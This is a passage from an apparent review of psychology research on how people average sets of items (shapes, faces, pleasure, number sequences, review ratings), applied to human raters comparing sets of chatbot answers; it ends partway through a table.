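With sets of two and four, the simulation used every dot and still performed worse, so its estimates of individual dots must have been too inaccurate. This could also explain why it performed worse with sets of nine and 16. Solomon adds that choosing cleverly among separately perceived items can produce fairly high efficiency. The experiments make it unlikely that people rely on one random item, but they don't establish how many items people use.

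### Larger sets, wider spreads and lopsided sets

Ariely's thresholds stayed level or fell slightly as the groups grew from four spots to 16. Researchers often cite this as a strength because it suggests that people can take in a large group as easily as a small one, but it is less encouraging for comparing policies. Tokita and colleagues sampled their dots at random from a distribution, much as a chatbot's answers are random draws from its policy, and the correct answer depended on the average of the whole distribution. A perfect averager's d′ would have been almost three times as high with 16 dots as with two, but the observers showed no significant improvement.

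Alvarez suggests that two effects may cancel out. Each extra item improves the estimate of the average, but it also leaves less attention for the others, so people perceive every item less precisely. Tokita and colleagues measured this loss by marking one dot just after the set disappeared and asking about its size. The average threshold for judging that dot rose from about 14% in sets of two to 28% in sets of 16, compared with 3–6% for a dot shown alone. Larger sets made people less accurate about individual members, even where the accuracy of the average was unchanged.

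Larger sets help in some experiments. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib cite work by Robitaille and Harris in which people judged averages better as the set grew. Tokita and colleagues asked people which of two sets varied more in size, and accuracy rose with the number of items. However, people find variation harder to judge than averages. The students who saw strawberries needed a difference of about 39% in the standard deviation of the sizes, compared with 8% for the mean. Those who judged the mean well weren't noticeably better at judging variation (the correlation was only 0.14). A developer who wants raters to judge variety therefore can't select them by testing how well they average.

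The average is harder to judge when the items vary more, as Ariely found with dissimilar spots, and Whitney and Yamanashi Leib report the same pattern across many studies. The shape of the distribution matters less, as long as it is symmetrical.

Lopsided sets cause a systematic error. In *Ensemble averaging*, Iakovlev and Utochkin (2023) showed 12 experienced observers 24 triangles for half a second and asked them to set another triangle to the average direction. In some sets, most triangles pointed in similar directions and the rest were spread out to one side. The observers' answers shifted from the true mean towards the most common direction, as if they gave the minority too little weight. Iakovlev and Utochkin reproduced the shift with a model of the visual system in which each triangle activates many neurons with different preferred directions, and the most active neurons determine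 the perceived average. In the model, triangles that point in similar directions activate the same neurons, so their effects add up.

This error matters because set comparisons are most useful when the quality of outputs is skewed, as with a chatbot that is usually pleasant but occasionally dangerous. A rater who averaged its answers the way these observers averaged triangles would give the dangerous ones too little weight. But a dangerous answer may attract far more attention than an unusual triangle, in which case the rater could give it too much weight.

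### Reporting a whole distribution of colours

A chatbot whose answers are all mediocre can have the same average quality as one whose answers are either excellent or terrible. Khvostov, Ásgeirsson and Kristjánsson (2025) found in *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions* that people can consciously report more about a group than its average and rough variation, which many psychologists have believed to be the limit.

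Ten people saw 36 coloured discs for 800 milliseconds. A colour then appeared, and they used a slider to say how many of the discs had been that colour, from 0 to 8. The discs' colours followed one of three patterns around a central colour: most discs near the centre, equal numbers of each colour, or two clusters with none at the centre. All three patterns had the same average and range. Over many trials, the answers followed the pattern on display. People gave the central colour the highest numbers when it was the most common, and gave it lower numbers than the outer colours when there were two clusters. All ten participants showed this difference.

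Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to tell apart two displays with different distributions, and people did badly. Khvostov and colleagues asked about one colour at a time, which may be an easier test of the same knowledge. Their participants also had 80 practice trials in which they were shown the correct answers.

The participants captured the shape of each distribution better than its size. Their answers rose and fell only about a third to a half as steeply as the true counts, so they understated how much more common some colours were than others. The curves combine many trials, and one person's answer on a single trial was much less reliable.

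Khvostov and colleagues estimated that a person would have had to sample between 19 and 36 of the discs to do this well, far more than the three or four objects people can hold in working memory. The estimate depends on their model of sampling, which scales up the count from a small sample by a random factor and so may understate how accurate small samples can be. Even so, three or four discs seem too few for anyone to recover three different patterns. For set comparisons, the result suggests asking narrower questions. A rater who can't say which of two sets is better balanced might still estimate how often each kind of output appeared.

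### How circles differ from chatbot answers

All of these features are visible at a glance. An observer can see sixteen circles in half a second, whereas a rater needs many minutes to read two sets of eight 200-word answers and never has them all in view at once. Psychologists' explanations of ensemble perception also rely on the visual system, where some neurons respond to particular tilts or colours and others pool their signals over a wide area. No comparable mechanism is known for judging the quality of an argument. The closest match among AI outputs would be a set of pictures and a question about something plainly visible, such as which image generator produces darker scenes.

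Experimenters can also physically measure a circle's size or a tilt, so they can calculate a threshold or an efficiency. The quality of a model's answer has no such physical scale. Even for circles, the correct mean depends on how size is defined. When Chong and Treisman asked people to match the mean size of two circles, people chose sizes between those given by the mean diameter and the mean area.

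Skill at averaging one kind of thing may not transfer to another either. Yang and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.51 between people's accuracy at averaging size and at averaging tilt. But Florey and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy at averaging faces was unrelated to accuracy at averaging simple features such as tilt and colour. If skill with tilted lines doesn't carry over to faces, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to written answers.

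The short displays could make people look worse than they would be as raters. A planner with an hour can reread each answer, take notes and score it before giving a verdict, none of which is possible in half a second. That process would be more deliberate than ensemble perception, and its accuracy would depend more on the planner's memory and patience than on eyesight.

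## How people average faces, pleasure and value

Judging a facial expression, or how much pleasure a picture gives, takes interpretation and sometimes taste, so it is more like judging a chatbot's answer than estimating the size of a circle is. People can average such things across a group, but they don't give every member equal weight. In some experiments extreme members count for more than their share, and in others for less. How much weight extremes get matters most when raters are judging a chatbot that is usually good and occasionally terrible.

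### When extreme items count for too much

Amplification pulls a judged average towards the most intense or noticeable members of a group. Kanaya, Hayashi and Whitney (2018), in *Exaggerated groups*, measured it with flickering discs. Twenty people watched 1, 4, 8 or 14 discs for three seconds and compared their average size with a single test disc that followed. In another session, they compared average flicker speed. The smaller sets were random selections from the same 14 values, so over many trials the true average was the same at every set size. People still judged the discs in sets of 8 and 14 to be larger on average than single discs or those in sets of 4, and the flicker seemed fastest in sets of 14.

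Kanaya and colleagues tested whether people just answer "larger" more often when there is more on the screen. Four identical discs produced no shift compared with a single disc, but four discs of different sizes did, and the shift was greater when the sizes varied more.

They attribute the exaggeration to large discs attracting attention. In a separate search task, people found a large disc among smaller ones faster than a small disc among larger ones. If people base their average mainly on the most noticeable items, and use about the square root of the number shown, they rely on the largest two discs in a set of four and the largest four in a set of 16. That is the top half of the smaller set but only the top quarter of the larger one, so the exaggeration would grow with set size.

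Goldenberg, Weisz and colleagues (2021), in *The Crowd Emotion Amplification Effect*, found a similar bias with faces. They altered photographs of a face in 50 steps, from neutral (1) to extremely angry or extremely happy (50). Fifty students saw between 1 and 12 versions of the same face for one second, then adjusted a single face to match the crowd's average emotion. On average, they set the face 2.87 steps too emotional. This overestimate grew with the number of faces and was slightly larger for anger than for happiness. The adjustable face always started at neutral, which should have pulled the answers down, so the experiment may understate the bias.

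Longer viewing did not reduce the excess. In a second study of 50 people, the overall excess was 2.39 points, and it was 0.65 points larger when the faces stayed on screen for 1.8 seconds than for one second.

A third study, also of 50 people, used crowds of 12 faces and tracked where people looked. People looked at only about three faces per crowd. They were no more likely to look at an intense face than a mild one, but they looked at intense faces for longer, and those who lingered on them most also exaggerated most. Goldenberg and colleagues also averaged the faces each person had looked at, weighted by viewing time. This average correlated at 0.45 with people's answers, compared with 0.26 for the true average of the crowd, so the answers reflected subsampling as well as amplification. The exaggeration was much smaller in this study, at 0.73 points, possibly because the eye tracker changed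 how people looked at the faces.

The 2.87-point shift on the 50-point scale was nearly 0.3 standard deviations, since the faces in a full crowd of 12 had a standard deviation of 10 points. That is about as large as the gap between the two policies in the earlier bell-curve example. Amplification should raise both judged averages by about the same amount if the two sets are equally large and equally varied, so the comparison should still hold. But if one policy's outputs vary more than the other's, amplification could hide a real difference or create a false one.

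These experiments used a scale that ran only from neutral to intense, whereas answers can be strikingly good or strikingly bad. *Role of facial familiarity and emotional expression intensity in ensemble emotion perception* (Awad, Emery and Mareschal, 2023) combined happy and angry faces in the same group. The experimenters showed 28 women groups of four different people for three seconds. Some groups had one fully happy face, two faces that were half as intensely angry, and one neutral face, so the group averaged to neutral on the experimenters' scale. Others had one fully angry face, two that were half as intensely happy, and one neutral face. In both cases, the women's judgements of the group shifted towards the one intense face.

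The half-strength faces were probably intense enough for this test. When people rated similar faces one at a time, the intense ones averaged 74 out of 100 and the milder ones 53, so two mild faces should have outweighed one intense face. The women did not look at the intense face more often in these groups, which is compatible with Goldenberg and colleagues' finding of longer looks rather than more frequent ones.

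Awad and colleagues also found that a familiar face could pull people's estimate of a group's average expression towards it. Half the women in the second experiment knew some of the people in the photographs. For these women, a friend or colleague with a mild expression influenced the estimate more than a stranger with an intense one. They rated familiar faces as more intense even when they saw each face alone, which may explain part of the effect. Someone rating a set of chatbot answers might similarly give extra weight to the one on a subject they know well, though the study didn't test this.

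### Exceptions and reversals

*The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* (Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested how general crowd amplification is. Participants saw a picture of an alcoholic or non-alcoholic drink, then either one face or 12 versions of it with different degrees of anger. In the first two experiments, with 145 and 110 American crowd workers, people overestimated anger by 1.36 and 1.13 points more for crowds than for single faces. In the third, with about 140 Australian students, the overestimate was instead 0.38 points smaller for crowds.

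Neither the drinks nor the gender of the faces reliably changed the difference between crowds and individuals. Race did, but not as Summerell and colleagues had predicted. In both experiments that varied race, people overestimated anger more in White crowds than in Black ones, but more in Black individuals than in White ones. Suggested explanations include people overcorrecting for prejudice and a growing public awareness of angry White groups, but the experiments tested neither.

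For set comparisons, this variation is more worrying than the average size of the bias. A constant exaggeration would largely cancel when a rater compares two sets of equal size. But if the exaggeration depends on what is in each set, it may bias the comparison even when both sets have the same true average and spread.

Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls (2025), in *Stay calm in crowds*, asked people to compare the numbers of emotional and neutral faces instead of judging intensity, and the bias went the other way. Their four experiments included 584 people. In the first, participants saw 30 photographs of emotional and neutral faces for five seconds and said whether there were equal numbers of each. The numbers seemed equal when there were about 15.1 emotional faces, so people slightly undercounted them. The same happened with simple drawings of angry faces, whether they appeared for two seconds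 or five.

When participants instead said whether angry or neutral faces were in the majority, the balance point was 15.86. This was the largest bias, but it amounted to less than one face in a set of 30. Luo and colleagues did not track eye movements, but they think people may turn their attention away from emotional faces to stay calm and get the task done.

In one experiment that mixed angry and happy faces, people slightly overcounted the angry ones in photographs but not in drawings. This is weak evidence for amplification. The team doubled its planned sample of 50 people per condition after early results pointed in the expected direction but weren't statistically significant, which raises the risk of a false positive.

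These results suggest that raters might exaggerate less if a developer asks them "how many of these answers are bad?" rather than "how bad are these answers on average?". However, a count does not distinguish a weak answer from a dangerous one.

*The effect of masks on the emotion perception of a facial crowd* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2023) used a task much closer to a set comparison. Forty students saw two crowds one after the other, for half a second each, and chose the one they would rather avoid. They knew the correct answer was the crowd with the more negative average. Each crowd had 1, 4 or 8 faces. The students answered faster when the crowds were larger, with about the same accuracy.

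Cho and colleagues regard the speed as a benefit of averaging, but a person who combined independent impressions of eight faces should also have been more accurate than with a single face. The faces within a crowd were fairly alike, covering about 10 steps on a scale of 51. Cho and colleagues cite work by Ji and Pourtois in which larger crowds made people less accurate when the expressions varied widely, but not when they varied little.

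Their experiment also showed the importance of making both sets equally easy to read. When a happy crowd wore medical masks and a neutral crowd did not, people judged the happy crowd more negative 53% of the time. When only the neutral crowd wore masks, this fell to 17%. A similar problem could affect comparisons between two sets of chatbot answers if only one chatbot's formatting displays properly.

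### When outliers count for too little

In some experiments, people do the opposite of amplification and give less weight to items that lie far from the rest. Psychologists call this robust averaging. According to *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* (2017), Haberman and Whitney first showed it with facial expressions, and de Gardelle, Summerfield and colleagues then found it when people averaged colours and shapes. An ideal observer would weight all items equally if they were equally reliable. But as the paper's title indicates, discounting outliers can make sense for an observer whose mental calculations are noisy.

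Larsen and colleagues found more of this discounting when the colours in a group varied widely, which is also when outliers move the true average most. *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* (Gibbs, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and adapts the task to faces. The researchers showed 206 students eight faces at a time for two seconds, with expressions from angry through neutral to happy, and asked whether the faces were more positive or more negative on average. They predicted that faces close to the group's average would influence the answers more than outlying ones.

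The same person could show both patterns, giving too much weight to intense faces and too little to unusual ones, because an unusual face isn't always an intense one. In the crowds that Goldenberg and colleagues used, the most intense face was usually also the most noticeable. But in a happy crowd from the experiment by Gibbs and colleagues, the unusual face might be a neutral one.

The question people are asked may also matter. To report how angry a crowd is, they need to take account of how intense each face is. If they only have to say "positive" or "negative", they can count the faces of each kind, and an extreme face then counts no more than a mild one. Feedback may matter too. Larsen and colleagues gave people feedback on their answers, so they could learn which colours misled them. Goldenberg and colleagues reported no such feedback.

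A two-way scale and a simple choice do not guarantee robust averaging. Awad and colleagues showed people faces ranging from angry to happy and asked them to choose between "happier" and "angrier", but one intense face still pulled their judgement towards it. Each group had only four faces, so a single one was harder to dismiss as an outlier. When people see items one at a time, the order can also matter. *Peak-at-end rule* reports that early outliers get less weight and late ones get more.

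The wording of the question could therefore change the result when people rate chatbot answers. A rater asked which chatbot is "usually better" may overlook a rare disastrous answer, while one asked how harmful each chatbot is may dwell on it. This is a guess from experiments on faces, and how bad the answer is may well matter more than the wording.

### Averaging pleasure and other impressions

Pleasure has no physical scale, so researchers compare a person's judgement of a group with judgements of its members. Yamanashi Leib, Kosovicheva and Whitney (2016) used this method in *Fast ensemble representations for abstract visual impressions* to study how lifelike groups of objects seemed. Other people's ratings of the single objects predicted the group judgements well, although no simple visual feature determines how lifelike something looks. Iakovlev and Utochkin list economic value as another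 abstract quality that people can summarise across a set.

Brielmann and Pelli (2020) came closer to testing taste in *The pleasure of multiple images*. They showed 25 students four pictures at once for a fifth of a second and asked them to rate the pictures' combined pleasure from 1 to 9. The students later rated each picture alone, so Brielmann and Pelli could calculate what each student's average should have been.

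The combined ratings followed the average of the four separate ratings, but not exactly. For 22 of the 25 students, they fitted a straight line:

combined rating ≈ −1.4 + 1.2 × average of the single ratings.

These values are for trials in which the students knew beforehand that they would rate all four. A set with an average of 3 would be rated about 2.2, one with an average of 5 would be rated 4.6, and one with an average of 7 would be rated 7.0. The line always rises, so this bias wouldn't change which of two sets the same person preferred. The other three students had a much flatter line, so a difference between two sets would produce a smaller difference in their ratings, which random error could more easily hide.

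Brielmann and Pelli did not ask participants for an average, so people seem to average pleasure without being told to. The researchers compared three formulas for the combined ratings, but all three started from the simple average of the four pictures. The experiment therefore does not show whether the best or worst picture had more influence than the others.

The combined ratings also varied about as much as ratings of one picture, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for both. If the errors in the four impressions had been independent and the students had averaged the impressions without adding further error, the standard deviation would have halved. Brielmann and Pelli conclude that most of the noise arises after people combine the pictures.

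Showing more pictures can't reduce that kind of error. Suppose a rater rates two sets separately, each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one set is truly a point better. The rater will put them in the right order about 68% of the time, however many pictures each set contains. Choosing directly between two sets may be less noisy than rating each one, since the rater doesn't have to use the scale consistently.

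The students also had trouble keeping track of individual pictures. On some trials, they learned which picture to rate only after the pictures had disappeared. On those trials, they underrated the pictures they enjoyed most when they saw them alone. Above 4.6, their ratings rose on average only half as fast as they should have, so a picture they would rate 8 alone would get about 6.3. If the same happens with AI outputs, a rater who has to hold several in mind may underrate an excellent one. But the students saw the pictures for only a fifth of a second, far less time than anyone would allow for comparing image generators.

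### The influence of past rewards

People can give some items more weight for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Value associations bias ensemble perception* (Dodgson and Raymond, 2019), about 20 people first earned points for estimating the average size of 12 circles. They could earn up to 1,000 points when the circles were one colour but only 10 when they were another. They then repeated the task without rewards, using circles in a mix of three colours.

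People overestimated the average area by about 39% when the valuable colour marked the four smallest circles, and by about 45% when it marked the four largest. Part of the overestimate comes from the scoring, which averaged the logarithms of the areas and so set a lower target than the ordinary average, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. The difference was small, with estimates roughly 4% larger in the second case, but it occurred even though colour was irrelevant and people had no reason to favour the valuable one.

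The bias disappeared in a second experiment, in which a coloured pattern immediately replaced the circles and cut short further processing. Dodgson and Raymond suggest that people quickly form an impression of the whole group and then, if they have time, mix in their memory of a few prominent members. This fits the finding that longer viewing increased the exaggeration of crowd emotion. It is also a reason to doubt that raters will be less biased just because they have minutes rather than milliseconds.

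Paid raters also learn what earns rewards. If the company has often praised them for choosing answers with a confident tone or neat lists, such answers might have extra influence when they later judge accuracy. No experiment here tested this, and a learned preference for lists is more complicated than a learned link between a colour and points.

### Why both sets should have the same number of outputs

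When people value a set by its average, adding something of positive value can make the set seem worse. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked people what they would pay for dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

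List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, found the same reversal with real bids for baseball cards. People who saw only one bundle bid more for ten good cards than for the same ten plus three of lower value, but people who could compare the bundles preferred the larger one. Hsee argues that people find it hard to judge the number of pieces in a set without another set to compare it with, but can easily tell that broken cups are bad. When they see both sets, they easily notice the extra pieces.

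Judging a dinnerware set by its average piece is a mistake, because a buyer can throw away the broken cups and keep the rest. With policies, the developer often wants to know the average. The averaging that misled Hsee's buyers would therefore help a rater, but only if the rater sticks to it. Raters in a set comparison see both sets, however, and Hsee's and List's participants gave credit for quantity when they did too.

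Suppose chatbot A gives eight answers with an average score of 6, and chatbot B gives five with an average of 8. B has the higher average, but A has the higher total, 48 to 40. A rater who thinks of each set as a collection of useful proposals could reasonably choose A. If both chatbots give eight answers, the set with the higher average also has the higher total, so judging by either leads to the same choice. Equal numbers also prevent amplification from favouring the larger set.

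A developer can easily break this rule by accident. If B fails to answer three of the eight prompts and the developer leaves those failures out, the rater sees only the five good answers. The failures should stay in the set as outputs. Removing a chatbot's weakest answers to save reading time causes the same problem, because the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample of the policy.

### Seven good answers and one terrible one

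The city planner now compares two sets of eight answers. Seven of chatbot A's answers score 8 out of 10, but the eighth recommends closing the only bridge to a hospital and scores 0. All eight of B's answers score 7. Both sets average 7, so a rater who averaged perfectly would call it a tie.

If the planner gives each good answer a weight of 1 and the terrible one a weight of w, the judged average for A is

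56 / (7 + w).

| Weight of the terrible answer | Judged average for A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (robust averaging) | 7.5 | A is better |
| 1 (equal weights) | 7.0 | Tie |
| 3 (amplification) | 5.6 | B is better |

The weights of 0.5 and 3 are arbitrary illustrations of the two biases.

Subsampling would produce disagreement instead. A planner who reads three of A's eight answers at random has a 62.5% chance of missing the terrible one and would then give A an average of 8. A planner who reads the terrible one would give A an average of 5.3. Most planners would therefore choose A and a large minority would choose B, even though each correctly averaged the answers they read.

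A verdict for B doesn't prove amplification either. A planner who weighted all eight answers equally but scored the bridge closure at about −11 would also get an average of 5.6, and that score could be sensible for an answer that might lead to deaths. Scoring the eight answers separately would distinguish a biased average from a strong opinion, but only if the scale had no lower limit.

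## How people judge items read one after another

A planner has to read written answers one at a time, and so must judge them from memory, from an impression revised while reading, or from both. Psychologists have studied this mainly with quick sequences of numbers and faces. People average such sequences fairly well, but they tend to give intense items too much weight, and the order of the items can change their judgment.

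### Averaging streams of numbers

Numbers are convenient because the experimenter knows the exact average. Brezis, Bronfman and Usher (2015), in *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging*, showed 36 students sequences of 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers, at two per second, and asked them to set a slider to the average. Of two other groups of 18, one saw ten numbers per second and the other had to answer within 2.5 seconds. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on a slider from 0 to 100.

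| Numbers in the sequence | Two per second, no deadline | Ten per second | 2.5-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Brezis and colleagues explain the pattern with two processes, mental arithmetic and intuition. Arithmetic on remembered numbers is precise, but people can hold only about four numbers in mind, so it becomes less accurate as the sequence grows. Intuition pools the responses of many neurons, much like the model of how people average triangles. It registers each number imprecisely, but the errors partly cancel, so it improves with longer sequences. Students with no deadline seem to have used arithmetic for four numbers and intuition for 16. Those in a hurry could use only intuition, and their errors fell steadily as the sequences grew.

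Response times support this account. Without a deadline, students took 6.6 seconds to answer after four numbers but 4.4 seconds after 16, and taking longer improved accuracy only after four numbers. Their errors rose and fell by less than one point, although about 70% of the students individually showed this pattern.

For comparing policies, what matters is how well the answer reflects the source of the numbers. In the first experiment, the numbers from each source had a standard deviation of about 17. The average of n such numbers differs from the source's true average by about 17/√n through chance alone, and the student's own error comes on top of that. If the two errors are independent, the effective sample size is

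M = 17² / (17²/n + error²).

The errors in the no-deadline column give an M of about 2.3 for four numbers, 2.8 for eight and 3.9 for 16, close to the square-root rule from experiments on circles and tilted lines. Students therefore effectively used 57% of the numbers in the shortest sequences and 24% in the longest, both below the 64% needed to match separate pair votes. The estimate is rough, and half a second per number is much faster than anyone reads answers.

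Longer sequences did not make people less accurate here, but larger sets do when the numbers appear all at once. In a later experiment, eighteen people saw 4, 8 or 12 digits for 0.3 seconds and estimated the average. They did the same with tilted patches, either before or after the digits. They were most accurate with four digits, whereas the number of patches made no clear difference. Under a model in which people average only some of the items, they used an estimated 3.6 digits and 7.3 patches, with large differences between individuals. People can see a tilt directly, but they have to read a digit to know its value and read far more to know the quality of an answer. The digits are therefore probably the better guide to what raters would do.

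People can also judge how varied a sequence is. *Extracting Summary Statistics of Rapid Numerical Sequences* reports that people who saw four numbers per second could tell whether the variance was high, medium or low, with an average correlation of 0.74 between their judgements and the truth. Their estimates of the average were about as good, with correlations of 0.7–0.8. But the spread of a single quantity is much simpler than variety among proposals for a city's transport.

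### Remembering the items or keeping a running score

Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, used a slower task. They showed people sequences of seven two-digit numbers, one number every 2.5 seconds. Each sequence was worth its average in an invented currency, and people bid for it in an auction that rewarded them for bidding exactly what they thought it was worth.

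In the first experiment, with 135 people, one group only made bids, another only recalled the numbers, and a third found out only after each sequence which of the two tasks to do. The third group recalled 50% of the numbers, compared with 61% for the recall-only group, which suggests that the third group had been using some of their attention to keep a running score. Their bids were about as accurate as those of the bid-only group. In the second experiment, with 262 people, some had to do both tasks every time. Their recall barely suffered, but their bids became less accurate.

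Mason and colleagues then calculated how accurate the bids would have been if people had memorised the numbers and averaged the ones they could recall. This calculated accuracy was about the same as that of the actual bids from people who had nothing else to do. People who only memorised could recall about four of the seven numbers (61%), so keeping a running score of all seven was roughly as good as perfectly averaging four. That percentage is just short of the break-even point, so the slower pace may have helped.

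Yet most people relied at least partly on a running score even when they also had to remember the numbers. They could have earned about 23% more in the first experiment and 14% more in the second by using the memory strategy. If the same is true of reading answers, a rater who must judge a set and also remember details of its answers may do one of the tasks worse. Keeping all the answers on the screen would help. Writing down a score for each answer would also help, but the developer would then have sample-level scores and could let a program average them.

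Instructions can make a small difference to how accurately people average a sequence. In *Expecting to integrate additional information improves averaging of experience*, people averaged sequences of eight numbers with a typical error of 8.75 when they expected to combine the result with more information later, and 9.65 when they did not.

### Intense items stay in memory

Amplification, the bias that makes a crowd of faces seem more emotional than it is, also occurs when people see the faces one by one. *Amplification in the evaluation of multiple emotional expressions over time* (Goldenberg, Schöne and colleagues, 2022) reports nine studies with 1,583 people. In the first four, 377 people saw sequences of 1 to 12 photographs of the same person, one second each, showing different degrees of either anger or happiness. They then adjusted another photograph to match the average emotion, on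 the same 50-step scale as in the crowd experiments.

People overestimated the average in all four studies, by 0.75, 1.40, 1.31 and 3.95 steps. The overestimate appeared only in sequences longer than about four to six faces, and it grew by between 0.19 and 0.36 steps with each extra face. On this evidence, raters might show the bias when comparing two sets of eight outputs but not two sets of four. People overestimated anger more than happiness in two of the studies, but less in another.

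The fourth study gave the largest overestimate because the adjustable face people used to answer started at full intensity, while in the other three studies it started at neutral. This anchoring moved the answers by about 2.5 to 3 steps, more than the whole bias in any of the first three studies. A rating form with a slider that starts at 10 instead of 0 could have a similar effect. When raters compare two sets, the effect should mostly cancel if both sliders start in the same place.

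Goldenberg and colleagues attribute the amplification itself to memory. In the fifth study, 150 people saw eight faces and then picked which of two faces had been among them. They were more often right about intense faces and faces from later in the sequence. In the sixth study, 96 people saw sequences with all the mild faces in one half and all the intense faces in the other. They overestimated the average by 2.87 steps when the intense half came last and underestimated it by 1.31 steps when the intense half came first.

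Averaging those two figures roughly separates the biases. The average, an overestimate of 0.78 steps, is the amplification. The rest, about 2.1 steps in either direction, is an effect of order. The two halves differed by about 25 steps on average, so people behaved as if they gave the second half 58% of the weight and the first half 42%.

The team also compared three models of these answers. The first assumed only that people perceive some steps on the scale as larger than others, and the second added extra weight for recent faces. The third, which also gave extra weight to intense faces, fitted best. This result rules out uneven perception as the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence that memory is responsible, because a face could also gain weight by attracting attention when it first appears.

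The ninth study is more like judging answers. People watched videos of someone telling an emotional story, rated the emotion continuously, and gave an overall rating at the end. With neutral stories as the baseline, the overall rating was more extreme than the average of the viewer's continuous ratings, in the negative direction for negative stories and the positive direction for positive ones. The viewers weren't asked for an average, so they may have thought a story's strongest moments deserved more weight. If raters did this with chatbots, they would exaggerate the difference between a mostly good set and a mostly bad one without reversing it. They could rate a set that mixed excellent and terrible answers either too high or too low, and the photograph studies don't show which, because they never mixed anger with happiness.

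Extreme members can also distort people's memory of how common exceptions were. In *From Individual to Group Impressions* (1978), Rothbart, Fulero and colleagues had participants read about 50 men, one at a time. A fifth of the men were over six feet tall in one experiment and had committed crimes in another. Some participants read about slightly tall men or minor crimes, and others about extremely tall men or serious crimes. All participants read about the same number of exceptions, but those who read about extreme ones thought there had been more. The proposed reason is that people judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples, and extreme examples are easy to recall.

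Rothbart and colleagues also varied how many descriptions people had to remember. When there were few, participants kept track of individuals, so reading the same bad thing about the same person twice did not make the group seem worse. When there were many, the repetition did make the group seem worse, apparently because participants had lost track of who was who and judged the group by how often they had read something good or bad.

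These results weaken a suggestion from research on crowds of faces, where people who counted emotional faces were less biased than people who judged the average emotion. Those people could see all the faces at once, but a planner who has read 50 answers and is asked how many were bad has to count from memory. A single recommendation to close the bridge to a hospital could make bad answers seem more common than they were.

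### Sorting graded evidence into good and bad

Shoppers do something like a set comparison when they choose between two products with many reviews. Fisher, Newman and Dhar (2018) found that shoppers mostly separate good ratings (four and five stars) from bad ones (one and two stars), and pay too little attention to differences within each group, such as that between four stars and five. Fisher and colleagues call this the binary bias. Someone with an extreme form of it would judge a product only by its imbalance, the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones.

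Consider two products with ten ratings each:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Eight 4s, two 1s | Two 5s, eight 3s |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Good minus bad | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The averages are equal, but a shopper with the binary bias will prefer A. This shopper counts a 1 the same as a 2, so it doesn't matter that A's bad ratings are as low as possible.

The result depends on where people draw the line, and they may not draw it at three stars. Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, ran two experiments in which people judged ten products or services from their rating distributions. Ocean then fitted a weighted average:

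judged quality = (w₁ × 1 × n₁ + w₂ × 2 × n₂ + … + w₅ × 5 × n₅) / N.

Here n₁ is the number of one-star ratings, w₁ is the weight people give them, and so on, and N is the total number of ratings. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average. Ocean's estimates suggest that people treated one-star ratings as very negative and all ratings of three or more as similarly positive, with the dividing line at about two stars. By that standard, all ten of B's ratings are good, so B now beats A.

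The ordinary average was still the strongest influence on people's judgements, so the bias adjusts the average rather than replacing it. Flagging suspicious extreme ratings, or telling people that sellers manipulate reviews, did not significantly change the bias on average.

The binary bias doesn't depend on charts, although the bar charts in which shoppers usually see ratings may mislead them in their own way, as *Visual Distortion Bias in Consumer Choices* argues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes an experiment by Fisher and Keil in which 605 people saw 17 written claims in a row. One claim might be that a new medicine made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. People's overall summaries tracked the number of claims on each side.

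Fisher and Keil's experiment is probably the closest in this area to a rater reading chatbot answers, because people read short texts in sequence and gave one verdict at the end. If raters behave the same way, a dangerous answer will lower a chatbot's rating no more than a clumsy one, which is the opposite of amplification. As with faces, people may count items when each one clearly belongs to one of two categories, as claims about a medicine do.

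### How the order of items changes the verdict

Primacy is extra weight on the earliest items, and recency is extra weight on the latest. Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people form impressions of others, described both with a weighted average:

judgement = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Each s is the value of one item and each w is its weight. The term s₀ is the impression a person has before seeing any items. Primacy occurs when the early weights are larger, and recency occurs when the later weights are larger. Anderson attributed primacy to attention fading as the series goes on.

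The starting impression acts as an anchor. Suppose the planner has heard that chatbot A is worth an 8 and chatbot B a 5, and gives this reputation as much weight as two answers. Each chatbot then produces five answers that average 6. The planner rates A at (2 × 8 + 5 × 6) / 7, or 6.6, and B at 5.7, although the answers were equally good. With 20 answers from each, the ratings would be 6.2 and 5.9. Reading more answers weakens the anchor, and hiding the chatbots' names removes it.

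Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes the same judgement as a series of updates. When someone is estimating something like an average, the formula is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ(xₖ − Sₖ₋₁).

Sₖ is the judgement after k items, xₖ is the value of the newest item, and wₖ is the fraction of the way the judgement moves towards that value. If wₖ is 1/k, the second item moves the judgement halfway, the third moves it a third of the way, and so on. The result is the ordinary average, so the order makes no difference. Later items count for more if people keep making large adjustments (recency), and earlier items count for more if the adjustments shrink too quickly (primacy).

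Suppose chatbot A's five answers score 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3, an average of 6, and chatbot B's answers all score 5. The planner starts at the first score and then moves 40% of the way towards each new one.

| Order of A's answers | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 4, 3 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
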